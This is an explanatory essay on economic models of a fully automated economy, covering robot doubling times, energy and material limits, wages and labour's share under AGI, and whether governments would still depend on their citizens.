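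In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Forethought makes two estimates of how long the number of robots would take to double. The first is based on American manufacturers, whose physical capital is worth about twice the value they add in a year, so they would need about two years to reproduce it. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories would add to the cost and free design and planning would reduce it, which again gives a doubling time of about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

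Forethought's estimate is close to Binder's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Binder suggested Forethought's first method, and Forethought describes its own work as a rough research note.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If this takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit would have to intervene.

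The third stage pushes that limit further away by making the machines much smaller, because small things can reproduce faster. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. This stage is much more speculative than the second. Nobody knows how to build such machines, and the fact that flies reproduce quickly is weak evidence that machines of their size could help to build something like a power station.

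### Demand, resources and hidden shortages

An economy that doubles every year might produce more than people want to buy. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on Restrepo's chapter, points out that his model ignores the possibility that people will have enough. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, production would reach that level in a little over three years, so this reply applies only to the first few years of such growth.

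Later growth would need other buyers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that production could continue without ordinary consumers, because states want territory and rich owners might want to colonise Mars. Competition could also sustain demand, since a country that stopped expanding its industry would soon fall behind one that didn't. A lack of customers is therefore unlikely to prevent the first tenfold increase, although it may well prevent much later ones.

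Scarce materials could slow growth without stopping it. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output. If mining became ten times as expensive in the one-good example, materials would take up 0.59 of each unit of output instead of 0.5, and growth would fall from 73% to 58%. Some of this increase is likely. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today, so miners now process about four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Thompson and colleagues warn that rare earths and other materials that labour can't replace might still limit growth.

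Energy is a bigger constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. He estimates that the economy would double about every two years if it switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs.

Exponential growth also soon reaches physical limits. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. Energy use could double only 12 or 13 times before it equalled all that sunlight. If output doubled every year, growth could therefore last a decade or so on Earth, but not a century, unless each unit of output came to need much less energy.

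A subtler problem is that the tables record purchases in dollars. Binder argues that the tables, with 402 industries, are detailed enough for the dollar figures to track physical quantities closely. That is fairly convincing for steel, since one tonne is much like another. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

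Chip-making equipment is a harder case. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a chip plant can't replace one with simpler equipment of the same total price. An average for the whole industry doesn't show this kind of shortage. Binder's model covers the first few years, when shortages would matter most, but it is less detailed still, with 71 sectors. Shortages would probably delay the first few doublings more than the later ones, because an automated industry could eventually make the scarce machines too.

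The calculation also requires machines to do every task in the chain. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones until output had grown 20-fold. But if output doubled every year, engineers would have only a little over four years to automate those tasks, about as long as it takes to train a skilled technician.

### What would happen to wages?

Workers can earn a living in a fully automated economy as long as machines cost something to run. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, calls work such as producing energy and maintaining equipment "bottleneck" work because output can't keep growing without it. He calls work such as crafts or hospitality "supplementary" because output can keep growing without more of it. In his model, computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

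Wages then depend on the cost of replacing people. If a computer can do an engineer's work for $8 an hour, including the cost of any machinery it controls, no employer will pay the engineer more than $8. But an employer will pay up to that amount, because hiring the engineer frees the computer for something else. Musicians whose work nobody has automated face the same kind of limit, because someone would automate their work if their pay rose above the cost of doing so.

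Total output keeps growing with computing power, while the value of human work reaches a ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion people perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a second, while he puts all existing computers at about 10^21. Computing power would have to double about 16 times to match people, and labour's share could then be at most half. After seven more doublings it would be below 1%. The share could fall much sooner, because a computer may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

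A smaller share of a much larger economy can still mean higher wages. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model can't be lower than in a world without AGI. If they were, workers could leave, set up their own economy without AGI, and earn what they used to. Competitive employers would have to match that.

This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A separate economy would also need land, energy and minerals, and its members would have to outbid robot companies for them. Restrepo replies that even then, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, and that people own those resources. But many people own no land and would not benefit from higher rents.

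Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo starts from a world with no automation, whereas workers today already benefit from a great deal of it. Going from partial to full automation could therefore lower wages. They cite research by Autor and Thompson, which found that wages tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

The effects on workers during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing power, Restrepo expects total wages to rise steadily and workers to move gradually between tasks. If the limit is new algorithms, a whole occupation could lose its value very suddenly. Workers whose task is the last to be automated can earn a large premium, which vanishes once a program can do the task.

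Labour could keep some of its share of income if robots were expensive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work takes far more computing power than mental work. People then keep some essential physical tasks for a long time, and their share of income stays above zero. It stays there forever only if machines can never do those tasks or if computing power stops growing. Neither condition would hold in an economy that made all its technology without human labour.

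### Why the models disagree

Edhan and Hellman reach less reassuring conclusions about wages. In their model, production combines human labour, artificial labour (AI and robots that do people's work) and physical capital such as buildings and machinery. More artificial labour raises output, which helps workers, but it also competes with them. On balance, workers' total income rises if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α and falls if it is above, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is one third, the threshold is 3.

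The table shows what happens in this model when artificial labour increases by 10%, with physical capital and the set of automated tasks unchanged. In this example, people and machines each provide half of the combined labour at the start.

| Elasticity | Change in output | Change in labour's share | Change in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.3% | −2.4% | +0.8% |
| 3 | +3.3% | −3.2% | None |
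| 5 | +3.3% | −3.8% | −0.6% |

Labour's share falls in every row, even where workers earn more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern for any elasticity between 1 and 1/α, a range it describes as realistic. There is some historical support for this. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and further automation would still raise average wages. But people remained essential to nearly every industry in those years. Machines that can do everything a worker does are very close substitutes, so the elasticity under full automation would probably be well above 3.

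The bottom row seems to contradict Restrepo, who finds that total wages hold up even when computers can do all work. The main difference is that the table keeps physical capital fixed, so more robots have to share the same factories and each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less. If factories multiply along with robots, as in Binder's economy, this pressure on wages disappears. Wages would then depend mostly on things that robots can't make more of, above all land and natural resources.

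Edhan and Hellman also find that average pay can be misleading near full automation. If the share of tasks that need people halves from 2% to 1% and nothing else changes, workers' total income halves, but the number of jobs people fill also halves, to a close approximation. Pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or could even rise, so average pay among people with jobs doesn't show the fall in workers' total income.

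They call their central idea automation breakaway, which occurs when the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for further automation without borrowing workers' savings. For example, suppose machine owners receive $60 a year and save 40% of it, and further automation costs $26 a year. The owners save $24, so they need $2 from workers. If their income rises to $70, they save $28 and no longer need workers' savings. In the model, breakaway can happen while people still do many tasks. It can happen even if the latest round of automation reduces output, because the owners' share may rise enough to make up for it.

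### Would governments still need their citizens?

Workers who are no longer needed could lose political influence as well as income. Binder argues that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped hold rulers to account. Drago and Laine similarly argue that citizens can remove leaders from power partly because those leaders would have no economy or army without them.

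An industry without workers would weaken this hold because its owners could pay most of the taxes and it could supply large numbers of drones and other weapons that need few soldiers. Binder expects small countries with automated industries to be able to outfight much larger ones without them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. Rulers would therefore have a strong reason to favour investment over their citizens' consumption.

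The usual comparison is with oil states, whose governments gain little by educating their people because their money comes from oil wells. But these governments have behaved very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor.

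Eibl and Hertog attribute generous spending in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to the threat of revolt. If they are right, people in an automated state could lose this leverage, because drones and constant surveillance could make a revolt hopeless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a quieter loss of influence. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write laws and advise them how to vote, and protests would matter less to a government that didn't depend on the protesters' cooperation.

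Democracies also give citizens influence through their votes. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet they receive large pensions in most rich democracies, partly because so many of them vote. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

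But Norway is an imperfect precedent. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, so the government still depends heavily on other taxpayers, and it also needs people to serve as police officers and soldiers. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* also rejects the comparison between Norway and Congo, arguing that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions caused their different outcomes.

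Taxes on machines could replace taxes on wages. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it while they still have reason to serve their citizens. Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed its AI industry to support its people could fall behind others.

In the one-good example, if the government gave 5% of output to citizens, growth would fall from 73% to 65%. After five doublings of output, or little more than five years, that 5% would be worth 1.6 times today's entire output. But a rival that started at the same size and gave its citizens nothing would be 2.3 times as large after ten years. A country at peace could easily afford the tax, but it would be risky during an arms race, so agreements between countries might help citizens as much as the tax itself.

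Citizens could also own part of the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. A share in a company gives its holder a legal claim to income, unlike a benefit that parliament votes on every year. But ownership is now very unequal, and Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power before any such scheme existed.

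Ownership and taxation depend on courts that the government obeys. Today a ruler who ignores the courts needs police and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Automated forces would obey whoever controlled them. Laws about who may command such forces, and technical safeguards to enforce those laws, would therefore matter at least as much as laws about income.
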